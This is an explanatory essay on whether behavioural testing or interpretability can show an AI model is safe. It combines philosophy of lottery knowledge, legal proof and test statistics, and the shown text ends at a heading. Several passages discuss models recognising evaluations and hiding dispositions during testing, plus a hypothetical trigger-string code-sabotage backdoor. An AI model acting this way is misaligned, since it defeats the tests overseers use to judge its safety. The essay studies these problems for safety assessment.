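# Knowing that an AI model is safe: evidence from testing its behaviour and evidence from its internal workings

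## The question and the two kinds of evidence

A developer of an AI model can collect two kinds of evidence about whether the model is safe. It can run the model on many inputs and check the outputs, or it can examine the numbers inside the model and try to work out why it behaves as it does. Practically all useful safety assessments today rely on behaviour, according to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), because researchers do not yet understand model internals well enough to judge safety from them. Some researchers hold that behaviour alone can never establish that a model is safe, and that an explanation of the internals could. Whether they are right depends partly on facts about AI models and partly on the older philosophical question of how knowing something differs from very probably being right about it.

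Suppose a developer tests a new model on 100,000 prompts, the texts that users send to a model, drawn at random from the model's expected use. A violation is any response or action that breaks the developer's safety rules. The developer checks every response with a method that misses no violations, and finds none. After release, the model will serve a billion requests. What does the developer now know about the model?

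Real practice is close to this example but messier. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations with an older model, deleting its last reply and having the candidate model write a new one. For this procedure, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled uniformly from ChatGPT traffic and analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). By OpenAI's account, the method cannot measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and a run of a million samples would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. The 100,000-prompt example also leaves out the problems that people may use a new model differently from the old one and that automated graders make mistakes. It does reflect the difference in scale between testing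 and use, which is normal in the industry. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, and models in use at billions of queries a day.

### Weights, activations and behaviour

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice usually involves chance, so the same prompt can produce different responses.

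The computation runs through a neural network made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from other units by the strengths of the connections between them, then adds up the results. Those strengths are the model's weights. A large model has billions of them, and training adjusts them little by little until the model does well at its task. The activations are the numbers that the units take on while the model processes a particular input. They change from prompt to prompt, while the weights stay the same unless the developer continues training the model after release. In that case, the old test results describe a model that is no longer running.

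No engineer chooses a model's individual weights. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei credits Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, with the saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". The developer has every weight and can record every activation, but still has no description of what they do together.

Behavioural evaluation means running a model on chosen inputs and judging only its outputs and actions. Examples include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Some evaluations measure capabilities, or what a model can do, and others measure propensities, or what it tends to do. A model has a clean test record if it commits no violations in a set of such tests.

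Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its weights and activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for work to count as mechanistic. It must deal with the model's internals and support causal claims, usually by changing something inside the model and observing the effect. An explanation that meets both conditions is a mechanistic account. In the survey's notation, the model is a function f_θ, with weights θ, from a set of inputs X to a set of outputs Y. Behavioural study examines pairs (x, f_θ(x)) for inputs x in a finite test set D, a subset of X, while mechanistic study examines θ and the activations through which f_θ computes its outputs.

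Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give a small example of such an account in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In the programming language Python, quoted text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The researchers trained small networks on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, then looked for the part of a network that picks the closing mark. They found a circuit, a small set of connected components that carries out one task. An early layer turns the opening mark into a detector signal, which is on for either kind of mark, and a type signal, which is positive for one kind and negative for the other. A component in a later layer uses the detector signal to find the opening mark and copies the type signal to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark.

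Gao and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation, and the model still did the task almost perfectly. When they instead disabled only the circuit's nodes, performance fell sharply. So the circuit was sufficient and necessary for the task. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and interpreting a circuit of this sort by hand took a researcher about a day. The result covers one behaviour of one small model. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), these networks are much smaller than leading models, and large parts of their computation remain unexplained.

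A probe is a less demanding way of looking inside a model. It is a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's activations to detect some property, such as whether a statement in the prompt is true. A probe that works shows that the activations carry information about the property, but not that the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues therefore count probing as mechanistic only when researchers also alter the activations the probe identified and see whether the behaviour changes.

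### Four meanings of "the model is safe"

The developer in the example might want to say that the model is safe, and could mean any of four things:

- The next-request claim: the model will commit no violation on the next request.
- The rate claim: the model's violation rate in expected use is below some stated figure.
- The whole-deployment claim: the model will commit no violation in any of the billion requests.
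- The absence claim: the model has no disposition of a given harmful kind, on tested and untested inputs alike.

Tests directly address only the rate claim. The 100,000 prompts are a random sample from expected use, so they can be used to estimate the rate in that population. How low a rate the clean record supports can be calculated using statistical theory. The inference requires the sample to resemble later use, and most real test suites are not built to meet that condition, since their designers pick prompts for being difficult or dangerous.

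The test record is indirect evidence for the claim about the next request. If violations are rare among requests in general, the next request is unlikely to produce one. But the developer has not examined that request, and the record is relevant to it only because it belongs to the same population as the test prompts.

The whole-deployment claim is far more demanding than either. Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of a query as the probability that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If the queries in a deployment are x₁ to xₙ and their elicitation probabilities are p(x₁) to p(xₙ), the probability of at least one bad response is

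1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)).

The chance of at least one violation rises with each further query that could elicit one, so a deployment can be likely to produce a violation even though each request is very likely to go well. A model that breaks the rules once in ten million requests would very probably pass the developer's test, and would then commit about a hundred violations in a billion requests. A hundred is tolerable for some harms, but even one may be too many for others, such as giving working instructions for a chemical weapon.

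An absence claim is about the model itself, not about how it behaves over a period of use. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a model can likewise have a disposition that never shows. Suppose a model sabotages computer code whenever a prompt contains a certain string of characters, but no user ever types the string. The whole-deployment claim is then true and the absence claim is false. The opposite is also possible, because responses involve chance. Jones and colleagues found that many queries that nearly always produce a refusal still have a small probability of producing harmful instructions. A similarly rare deceptive response could make the whole-deployment claim false, while the absence claim remained true because the model had no standing tendency to deceive its users.

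A test can refute the claim that a model lacks some ability or tendency by finding one clear instance of it, but confirming the claim is harder. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that success at a task proves the model can do it, while failure may only mean that the testers took the wrong approach. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% of them on a first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises the same problem with Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme against its developers. According to this critique, passing a test shows that the model did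 not act in a certain way on that occasion, but leaves open whether it could have.

Propensities raise a further difficulty, because a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it, as Seth and Sankarapu (2026) observe in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They argue that behavioural evidence is enough to show limits on bias or the presence of a capability, but not the absence of deception or hidden objectives. Their position paper supports this classification by argument rather than measurement.

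### Evaluation awareness

A model can hide a property during testing only if it has some way to tell tests from real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may or may not change its behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a set of tests for evaluation awareness, measures only whether a model can recognise an evaluation. It does not measure how likely a model is to consider unprompted whether it is being tested and act on the answer, because methods for measuring that are still at an early stage.

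Researchers look for evaluation awareness both in what models write and in their activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did both on six openly available models. To build a probe, they took 16 pairs of prompts similar to "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and averaged the difference in activations within each pair. This average gives a direction in the space of activations, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction. Given one prompt from a benchmark and one from a log of real conversations, the probe ranked the two correctly more than 70% of the time at each model's best layer, compared with 50% for guessing. Benchmark questions and real conversations also differ in subject and style, so this result may partly reflect those differences.

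The models' responses contained much less evidence of evaluation awareness. A second language model read their responses to benchmark prompts and found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of them, and the probe's score for a prompt poorly predicted whether the response mentioned a test. Yet in three of the models, Olmo3-7B, Olmo3-32B and Qwen3-8B, Heidari and colleagues found that pushing the activations towards the "evaluation" side during generation raised the second model's average score for such signs. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it has not recognised the test.

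In the 100,000-prompt example, the problem is smaller than usual because the prompts come from expected use and should resemble it. This fits OpenAI's report that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as evaluations, compared with nearly 100% of traditional evaluations. But random sampling does not protect against a disposition whose trigger is absent from the sample.

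### The lottery ticket and the thesis

Suppose a woman holds one ticket in a fair lottery with ten million tickets and one winner. Before the draw, her chance of losing is 99.99999%. Most people are reluctant to say that she knows her ticket will lose, and if she did know, she would have no reason to keep it. If she then reads the winning number in a newspaper and sees that it is not hers, people readily say that she knows she lost, although newspapers sometimes misprint numbers. Philosophers call a statement like "this ticket will lose" a lottery proposition: it is very probable, but only the odds support it. They disagree about what the newspaper provides that the odds don't. The developer with a clean test record might be in the same position as the ticket holder before the draw, with excellent odds that the next request will go well but without knowing that it will.

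Tests only sample a model's behaviour. Many who favour mechanistic interpretability think that an explanation of the behaviour would also cover the untested cases. The idea is appealing because the same weights produce the response to every prompt, including prompts that nobody has tried. Barez and colleagues write that mechanistic methods are most needed for purposes such as showing that a model lacks a capability and giving guarantees that hold beyond the tested range of inputs. Amodei similarly argues that developers struggle to rule out harmful behaviour because they do not understand the mechanisms that would produce it.

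Another circuit from Gao and colleagues illustrates the thesis, because understanding it helped the researchers predict a failure before they tested for it. One of their networks had to close nested lists in Python with the right number of brackets. The circuit estimated the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers expected the network to make mistakes on long lists, and it did when they tested it.

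The thesis makes one claim about tests and another about explanations, and either could be false while the other is true. A long enough record of clean tests might give knowledge. Explanations might also rest on sampling, since researchers check them on a finite number of inputs. Researchers may also be unable to produce such an explanation for a model of commercial size. Seth and Sankarapu think that behavioural evidence cannot support claims that a model has no hidden objectives, and that mechanistic interpretability is not yet mature enough to support those claims on its own.

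## Philosophical arguments: why high probability may fall short of knowledge

Most philosophers who write about lotteries agree that someone who reads the result in a newspaper knows that a ticket lost, while a ticket holder who has only the odds does not, however long they are. Zhao (2026) points out in *Solving the Lottery Problem* that this is puzzling because a misprint may be no less likely than a winning ticket. If the ticket holder needed only a slightly higher probability, it is hard to see how a newspaper that makes mistakes could provide it.

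Suppose that, in the lottery with ten million tickets, the newspaper misprints the winning number once in 100,000 draws. A reader's belief about which number won is then wrong a hundred times as often as a ticket holder's belief that she will lose, yet people still say that the reader knows which number won. The reader's belief about her own ticket is a less clear example. If she already knows the odds, she is wrong about it only when her ticket won and the paper also misprinted the number, which is less likely than either event alone.

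Gardiner's *Legal Evidence and Knowledge* gives an everyday example of how a highly probable belief can fall short of knowledge. Millie asks Jim for his middle name, and he truthfully answers "David". Some people lie about their middle names or leave out one they dislike, so if Millie asked 10,000 people, perhaps more than one would give a false answer. Lottie holds one of 10,000 lottery tickets and believes that it has lost. If all 10,000 holders reasoned as she does, exactly one would be wrong. Millie's belief may therefore be more likely to be false than Lottie's, yet people usually judge that Millie knows and Lottie does not.

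### What people say about lottery tickets

Philosophers who rely on this judgement often assume that everyone shares it. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2017) tested that assumption in *Lottery judgments* with two online surveys of native English speakers. They recruited 500 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and kept 437, after removing those who failed a comprehension question, the fastest and slowest respondents, and a few others.

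The participants read short stories about Harry, who owns one lottery ticket and believes that it has lost. In the second survey, the ticket had lost, and the researchers asked whether Harry was justified in believing this and whether he knew it. One group started with a raffle with a one in 10,000 chance of winning, then moved to lotteries with chances of one in 14 million and one in 100 million. The other group started with a chance of one in 10⁸⁰ and moved to lotteries with better chances.

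Participants called Harry's belief justified in 442 of 493 answers (90%), but said that he knew in only 94 of 494 (19%). The 19% includes a story in which Harry also reads a reliable report that the Mafia has rigged the lottry, and 24% said he knew in that case. When he had only the odds, between 14% and 17% did. Longer odds made no detectable difference to how often participants said he knew (11 of 78 for the raffle and 15 of 86 for the chance of one in 10⁸⁰), but they raised the share who called his belief justified from 82% to 97%.

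People seem to share the philosophers' judgement about the ticket, and they do not treat knowledge as a very high degree of probability. The surveys provide less evidence about the newspaper. The second had no story in which Harry learns the result from the news, and the first had one but covered only whether his belief was justified. In that survey, 96% called his belief justified after he had watched the winning numbers on television, compared with 83% when he had only the odds.

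### The lottery paradox

Most participants, then, called Harry justified and denied that he knew. The first half of that combination leads to a paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg published in 1961. It needs a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, and three principles about what a reasonable person may accept as true:

- High probability: it is reasonable to accept a claim whose probability is above some threshold, say 99%.
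- Conjunction: if it is reasonable to accept each of two claims, it is reasonable to accept both together.
- Consistency: it is never reasonable to accept a contradiction.

Each of the 1,000 tickets has a 99.9% chance of losing, so for each ticket it is reasonable to accept that it will lose. Applying the conjunction principle repeatedly makes it reasonable to accept that all 1,000 tickets will lose. But one of them is certain to win. Applying the principle once more makes it reasonable to accept both that some ticket will win and that none will, which violates the consistency principle.

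Raising the threshold does not remove the contradiction. For any threshold t below 1, it returns in a lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets, because each ticket's chance of losing is then above t.

Kyburg gave up the conjunction principle. Small risks add up, so a thousand independent claims, each 99.9% probable, have only about a 37% chance of all being true. Without the principle, however, a reasonable person can no longer rely on an argument with many premises, even if she reasonably accepts every one of them. Other philosophers give up the high-probability principle. They hold that the odds justify believing only that a ticket will very probably lose, not that it will lose. Ebert and colleagues attribute this view to Nelkin, Sutton, Smithies and Ebert's co-author Martin Smith.

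Sutton suggested that people who disagree are confusing the flat belief with the probabilistic one. Ebert and colleagues tested this by asking some participants about the probabilistic belief first, to make the difference clear. This had no significant effect, as these participants called the flat belief justified in 88% of their answers, compared with 90% for the others.

A similar argument applies to knowledge. Suppose the odds could give someone knowledge that a ticket will lose, and she happened to believe this about each of the 999 losing tickets but not about the winner. She would then know that each of those 999 tickets will lose. She also knows that one ticket will win, so she could work out the winning number before the draw. Anyone who finds this absurd has to say either that the odds do not give knowledge or that people cannot always combine what they know.

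### Statistical evidence in court

Legal scholars call a version of the puzzle the proof paradox. *Knowledge, individualised evidence and luck* (Mortini 2022) describes the two standard cases. In Blue Bus, a bus hits Jane's car and breaks her leg. She cannot tell what colour the bus is, but the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in town and the Red Bus Company runs the other 20%. In Prisoners, 100 prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack a guard. No evidence shows which prisoner did not take part. The authorities pick prisoner 54 and convict him.

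A claimant in a civil case normally has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. On one reading of the law, proof "beyond reasonable doubt" in a criminal case requires a probability of about 0.9 or more. By these standards, a probability of 0.8 is enough to find against the Blue Bus Company and 0.99 is more than enough to convict prisoner 54, yet both verdicts strike most people as unjust. The evidence could instead come from a witness. A friend tells Jane that he saw a blue bus hit her car, or a guard reports that he saw prisoner 54 join the attack, and tests show that identifications made in similar light are right 70% of the time. This testimony seems a better basis for a verdict than the figures, even though, taken alone, it makes the claim less probable than they did and falls short of 0.9 in the criminal case.

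The bus company's market share and the count of prisoners are statistical evidence, which bears on a case only through how often some feature occurs in a class that includes the case. Philosophers call the witness's report individualized evidence because it has some tie to the particular fact in question, though they disagree about what that tie is.

The bus case is based on a real lawsuit. Gardiner describes how a bus forced Betty Smith into a parked car in Winthrop, Massachusetts, at about one in the morning on 6 February 1941. Only one company, Rapid Transit, had a route along that street, and its timetable had a bus due at around that time. Smith had no figures, but by ordinary standards Rapid Transit was very probably responsible. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled against her in 1945. It accepted that the mathematical chances perhaps somewhat favoured her claim, but held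 that this was not enough because a private or chartered bus could have used the street.

The Prisoners case supports the puzzle less than it seems to. Mortini reports an objection by Steele and Colyvan that it is unfair to single out one prisoner when every other is equally suspect. A parking inspector who fined only one car in a row he knew was all illegally parked would be unfair in the same way, even though his evidence would not be statistical. Some of the discomfort about prisoner 54 may come from this unfairness rather than from the statistical evidence.

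### Causal connection and sensitivity

Many of the proposed explanations appeal to luck. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a belief can be reasonable and true and still fall short of knowledge. In a well-known example retold by Zhao, Catherine sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that a sheep is there. The animal she sees is a sheepdog, but a real sheep happens to be standing behind it. Her belief is true by accident, so it is not knowledge. Several philosophers have hoped that whatever excludes this sort of luck from knowledge would also explain what statistical evidence lacks.

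Thomson proposes, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), that evidence is individualized when it has an appropriate causal connection to the fact in question. She imagines that a weaving taxi forces a driver off the road in a town with two cab companies. In the MIT OpenCourseWare notes on her argument, Red Cab runs 60% of the cabs. That figure would have been the same whichever company's cab forced the driver off the road. But if a witness reports a red cab, the presence of a red cab probably caused the report.

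This also fits the lottery. The ticket holder's belief is based on the number of tickets, which has no such connection to the result of the draw. The newspaper reader's belief is connected to the result, because the draw led the paper to print the number she read.

Mortini objects that a causal connection can itself be a matter of luck. In his variant of Prisoners, a guard sees prisoner 58 attack and correctly identifies him, but the one innocent man in the yard is prisoner 58's identical twin. The causal chain from the crime to the testimony is complete, yet the verdict is right by luck, because the guard could easily have named the wrong man if he had happened to look at the twin. Some philosophers, including Ernest Sosa, accept that a person can know something despite misleading surroundings like these, and they would find the objection less damaging.

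Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) took up Robert Nozick's proposal that knowledge requires a sensitive belief, meaning one the person would not hold if it were false. The ticket holder's belief that her ticket will lose is not sensitive, because the odds would have led her to believe the same thing if it had been the winner. Someone who reads the result in the newspaper does have a sensitive belief, since the paper would have printed the ticket's number if it had won. In the prison yard, the figure of 99 in 100 would count against prisoner 54 whether or not he had joined in, while a guard would probably not have reported seeing him attack if he had stood aside. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher do not think that courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. As Mortini notes, their case for sensitive evidence in court depends more on incentives, because evidence that counts against a prisoner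 whatever he does gives him no reason to stay out of a riot.

In Zhao's counterexample, a lottery machine pays out at once when it issues the winning ticket, while holders of losing tickets have to wait for the announcement. Kattie, who does not know how the machine works, buys a ticket, gets no money, and concludes from the odds alone that she has lost. Her belief is sensitive, since if she had won, the money would have appeared and she would have believed that she had won. But she is no better informed than any other ticket holder, and she does not know that she lost.

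Nozick's own version avoids this result by asking what the person would have believed using the same method. If Kattie had won and had still gone only by the odds, she would have believed that she had lost, so her belief is not sensitive. But this version excludes too much. Cindy holds one of 100,000 tickets and infers that she is unlikely to win, and surely she knows this. Yet if someone had secretly rigged the draw in her favour, she would have reasoned the same way and falsely believed that she was unlikely to win.

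Sosa gives an example of the problem that does not involve a lottery. A man drops a rubbish bag down the chute in his apartment building and knows that it will soon be in the basement. If the bag snagged on the way down, which almost never happens, he would still believe that it would arrive. Much of what people know about things they have not observed is like this, and under a strict sensitivity condition none of it would count as knowledge.

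### Epistemic safety and normality

Duncan Pritchard's condition is that a belief must be epistemically safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false. This condition allows the man to know about his bag. Philosophers define safety more precisely using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone. A world is close to ours if little would have to change to bring it about. A safe belief is true in all the close worlds in which the person forms it by the same method.

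In a draw with numbered balls, only a few balls would have to fall differently for a losing ticket to win. A win is very improbable but still a close possibility, so the holder's belief that the ticket will lose is not epistemically safe. Pritchard thinks much more would have to be different for a reliable newspaper to print the wrong number. But judgements of closeness are hard to settle. McEvoy, whom Zhao cites, objects that newspapers do make such errors in the actual world, so the errors can hardly be remote possibilities.

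Zhao argues against epistemic safety with a case that does not depend on how easily a misprint could have happened. Jimmy buys one of 100,000 lottery tickets and believes, from the odds, that he will not win. The lottery company has run out of money and has secretly decided to name an unsold ticket as the winner. Jimmy could win only if the company's finances recovered, it dropped its plan, and his number came up. His belief could not easily have been false, so it is epistemically safe. But he reasons exactly as any other ticket holder does, and a fraud he is unaware of cannot have given him knowledge. A defender might answer that knowledge requires other things besides epistemic safety. Zhao replies that the defender must then explain Jimmy's ignorance in some other way, and that the same explanation may well cover the ordinary ticket holder too.

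Martin Smith replaces closeness with normality. Evidence normically supports a claim if, given that evidence, the claim's falsity would need special explanation. When a ticket wins a fair lottery, its win needs no special explanation, since some ticket had to win. But if a careful newspaper prints the wrong number, something must have gone wrong, and that needs explaining. Likewise, if the bus that hit Jane was one of the 20%, no special explanation is needed, but if a witness reported a blue bus and it was red, the witness must have lied or misperceived it.

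Normic support also offers a way to avoid Kyburg's paradox, because the odds do not normically support the argument's starting claim, that any given ticket will lose. It also preserves the conjunction principle, because if a special explanation would be needed for each of two claims to be false, one would also be needed for their conjunction to be false.

Zhao argues that Jimmy is a counterexample here too, since the company's plan makes his winning the abnormal outcome. This objection works against a theory on which the actual circumstances determine what is normal, even if nobody knows about them. It works less well against Smith's definition, which refers to the evidence. Jimmy's evidence describes a fair lottery, and a win in a fair lottery needs no special explanation. Zhao replies with the case of Tommy, whom someone has misled into believing that a fair lottery is rigged against him.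 A theory based on the person's own perspective would favour Tommy's belief that he will lose, but Tommy does not know this either. Smith, however, offers normic support as a condition on justified belief, so he can say that Tommy's belief is justified but is not knowledge.

A long run of chance events looks to be a harder case for Smith. Given that a coin is fair, a thousand heads in a row needs no more explanation than any other particular sequence of a thousand tosses. The evidence therefore does not normically support the claim that the coin will not land heads every time, although many people would say that they know it will not. (Philosophers have also built theories of risk on closeness and on normality, but those theories concern how to act more than what anyone knows.)

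### Relevant alternatives and explanation

Gardiner and Sarah Moss both explain why statistical evidence is weak by pointing to the alternatives it leaves open. On this approach, a person knows something only if she can rule out the relevant alternatives to it. Suppose Linda sees a bird and believes it is a house sparrow. If she cannot tell a house sparrow from a house wren, she does not know that the bird is a sparrow. She need not be able to tell it from a lifelike robot, because in ordinary circumstances she can properly ignore that possibility. To rule out an alternative, she needs evidence that distinguishes it from the truth.

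Gardiner argues that a win is a relevant alternative for a ticket holder because it could so easily happen and would matter so much. The odds are the same for the winning ticket as for the others, so they do nothing to rule out a win. In the prison yard, the count of 99 in 100 does not distinguish prisoner 54 from the one who held back. A witness who saw his face might be mistaken, but the testimony bears on whether prisoner 54 in particular took part.

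The weak point is the notion of relevance, which Gardiner admits is controversial. Suppose one rubbish bag in ten million snags in the chute. When the man drops a bag, he has no evidence that distinguishes one that will snag from one that will arrive, so he knows it will arrive only if he can ignore the possibility of a snag. The holder of a lottery ticket with the same odds cannot ignore the possibility of a win, so likelihood does not explain why he can ignore a snag. Gardiner mentions how striking and significant a win would be, but the ticket holder probably still would not know that she had lost even if the prize were small and she never thought about winning it.

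The last account is based on explanation, and Zhao defends it against all those based on closeness, normality or sensitivity. In its simplest form, a person knows something if she believes it because it is true. More exactly, the truth of the belief must play a crucial part in explaining why she holds it. The ticket holder has not checked the result, so the fact that her ticket lost does not explain her belief. The newspaper reader's belief comes from the report, and the draw explains the report. The account also gives the expected verdicts on Zhao's other characters. The fact that the ticket lost does not explain why Kattie or Jimmy believes that it lost. The way the lottery works makes Cindy unlikely to win, and it also explains why she believes that she is unlikely to win.

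Zhao considers a case in which a fact explains a belief only indirectly. Little Tom asks whether his father's ticket won. The father checks and sees that it lost, but to spare Tom's feelings he says only that the chance of winning is very low. Tom concludes that the ticket lost. The loss is part of the reason Tom believes this, but his only evidence is the odds. Zhao answers that the father's wish not to disappoint his son is a more prominent part of the explanation than the loss is. The account then needs a way to decide when a truth is prominent enough, and Zhao does not give a general rule.

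Beliefs about the future are a bigger difficulty, because a bag's arrival in the basement cannot explain why someone believed beforehand that it would arrive. Zhao's solution relies on a general belief. After dropping many bags down the chute, the man has come to believe that bags dropped there reach the basement under normal circumstances. The truth of this generalization explains why the earlier bags arrived, and so explains why he believes it. It also implies that the present bag will arrive if circumstances are normal. By contrast, the ticket holder knows only that each ticket has a very low chance of winning, which does not imply that hers will lose.

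Much depends on the words "under normal circumstances". The man has no special evidence about the bag he has just dropped. If he may assume that nothing unusual will happen to it, then someone who has watched thousands of single tickets lose might claim the same right to believe that tickets normally lose, and to conclude that hers will too. To deny her that right, Zhao would have to say that a snagged bag is abnormal but a winning ticket is not. That is very close to Smith's idea that only some errors call for special explanation.

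### Mortini's argument against any single condition

Mortini thinks it is a mistake to look for a single condition that defines individualized evidence, at least if the condition is causal or modal (about what would or could have happened). Philosophers first proposed causal connection, sensitivity and epistemic safety to separate knowledge from lucky true belief, and found counterexamples to each. Legal philosophers then used the same conditions to define individualized evidence. Mortini argues that the old counterexamples apply to these definitions too, and that the best explanation for the repeated failure is that no single condition of this type can succeed.

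On his account, the weak form of epistemic safety requires a belief to be true in most of the close worlds in which the person forms it on the same evidence, and the strong form requires it to be true in all of them. Suppose that prisoner 54 did attack the guard. He presumably did not do so on a whim, so he also attacks in most close worlds, where the belief that he is guilty is therefore true. This belief, though based only on statistical evidence, meets the weak condition, although Pritchard wanted epistemic safety to exclude it.

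For the strong form, Mortini changes the bus case. A crowd sees a blue bus hit Jane's car. She asks one bystander what colour it was, and he truthfully says blue. All the others would have said the same, except for one man who works for the Blue Bus Company and would have lied to protect it. Jane could easily have asked him instead. Her evidence is an eyewitness report, the standard example of individualized evidence, but in at least one close world the same kind of evidence leads her to a false belief. So neither condition distinguishes eyewitness reports from statistical evidence, since the strong one excludes both and the weak one admits both.

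The example does not quite fit Mortini's definition, which covers only worlds where Jane still believes that the bus was blue. The liar would have made her believe that it was not. Mortini's point does hold for a broader condition that Zhao describes, which requires that a person's method not easily produce false answers to the same question. Statistical evidence can still satisfy the weak form of that condition, because someone who applied the reasoning about prisoner 54 to every prisoner in the yard would be right 99 times out of 100.

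Mortini's general conclusion is less secure than his examples. He infers it from the failure of three proposals, which does not rule out a combination of conditions. He also does not directly address relevant alternatives or Zhao's appeal to explanation. He says the best reply for defenders of epistemic safety is to look at normal worlds instead of close ones, but he does not examine that reply. He also leaves open whether there is any real distinction between statistical and individualized evidence.

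### The case for accepting statistical evidence

Gardiner names Hill and Schechter, Reed, and Sosa among the philosophers who think that a ticket holder can know from the odds that she has lost. If they are right, there is no lack of knowledge to explain. One attraction of their view is that it treats odds and testimony consistently, since people readily grant knowledge based on the word of witnesses who are wrong more often than a belief based on the odds would be. Gardiner replies that the view becomes less plausible as the lottery gets smaller. A lottery with two tickets is a coin toss, and nobody can know from the odds alone that she has lost one. But this shows only that a probability of one half is too low. A witness who is right half the time does not give anyone knowledge either, and it does not follow that good witnesses never do. Gardiner also allows that statistical evidence might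 give knowledge if the probability were high enough, say 99.99999999%.

DNA evidence is a problem for those who draw a firm line between statistical evidence and other kinds. *Justice in epistemic gaps* (Ross 2021) defends the use of statistical evidence in some civil cases, and notes that some critics of such evidence make an exception for DNA matches, whose accuracy can in theory reach 0.9999999. That is also the probability that a single ticket will lose in a lottery of ten million. If such a high probability justifies the exception, the same exception should apply to the ticket holder's belief that the ticket will lose. A critic could instead say that a DNA match is not purely statistical evidence, because the culprit usually left the sample that led the police to him.

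Ross is mainly concerned with the people who lose when courts refuse to act on statistics. When a harm must have come from one of a group of companies and no evidence shows which, letting them all off can be a serious injustice to the victim. Courts have occasionally taken the same view. Mortini describes the doctrine of market share liability, under which the makers of a defective product each pay in proportion to their market share when nobody can tell whose product did the damage. A law review article, *Statistical Evidence* (2022), goes much further and argues that statistical evidence should be enough by itself for a criminal conviction, because the defects philosophers have found in such evidence do not make courts any worse at establishing the facts.

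Experiments with mock jurors give these critics some support. Ebert and colleagues report a study by Wright and others (1996) in which 30% of participants held a defendant liable when statistics made liability 80% probable, and 63% did when the probability was 99.9%. So verdicts varied with the odds, whereas judgements about knowledge did not. Mortini mentions that the preference for witnesses may also be partly a bias. Jurors tend to organize evidence into a story, and eyewitness testimony is already in that form.

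The standards for a verdict may differ from the standards for knowledge. Ross argues in *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence* (2021) that legal theory must consider the particular tasks of a legal system and cannot simply take over rules meant for individual believers. Gardiner accepts that bare odds of the kind in Prisoners do not give knowledge, but doubts that legal proof requires it. A jury can follow every rule and convict an innocent person on compelling evidence, even though it cannot know that an innocent person is guilty. Civil courts also use standards that seem lower than knowledge. Gardiner suggests asking directly whether a verdict has the qualities that make it acceptable, such as that it could not easily be wrong or that the evidence rules out the relevant alternatives, without first asking whether the court knows.

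## Statistical theory: what a run of passed tests supports

Philosophers disagree about whether odds can give knowledge, but we can use statistics to work out how good the odds are after a clean test record. In the running example, a developer drew 100,000 prompts at random from expected use and saw no violation. How strongly this result supports the claim that the model is safe depends on the number of tests, the number of requests the model will later serve, and how likely rare failures were before testing.

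### An upper limit on the violation rate

Suppose a model commits a violation on a fraction p of requests. A randomly drawn prompt then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent prompts all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is very close to e^(−np), where e is about 2.718. A high violation rate makes a clean record unlikely, so a clean record counts against high rates. By convention, the 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

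(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives np ≈ 3 and so p ≈ 3/n.

After 100,000 passes, the upper limit on the violation rate is 3 in 100,000. A model at that limit would commit about 30,000 violations in a billion requests. To lower the limit to one violation per billion requests, the developer would need three billion clean tests. A claim about the whole deployment requires even more. For a billion requests to have a 95% chance of passing without a violation, the rate must be below about 5 in 100 billion, and lowering the limit to that rate would take about 58 billion clean tests.

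The 95% is not the chance that this model's rate is below the limit. If a company's models all have a violation rate of 4 in 100,000, about one in 55 of them will pass 100,000 tests, and every model that passes will have a rate above the limit. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, reject such confidence levels as a basis for accepting a program, because these levels don't account for how likely the program was to be faulty before testing.

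The limit also holds only if the grader catches every violation. If it misses a random tenth of them, the limit rises only from 3 to 3.3 in 100,000. But if it always misses one kind of violation, the passed tests set no limit on how often that kind occurs.

### The chance that later requests pass

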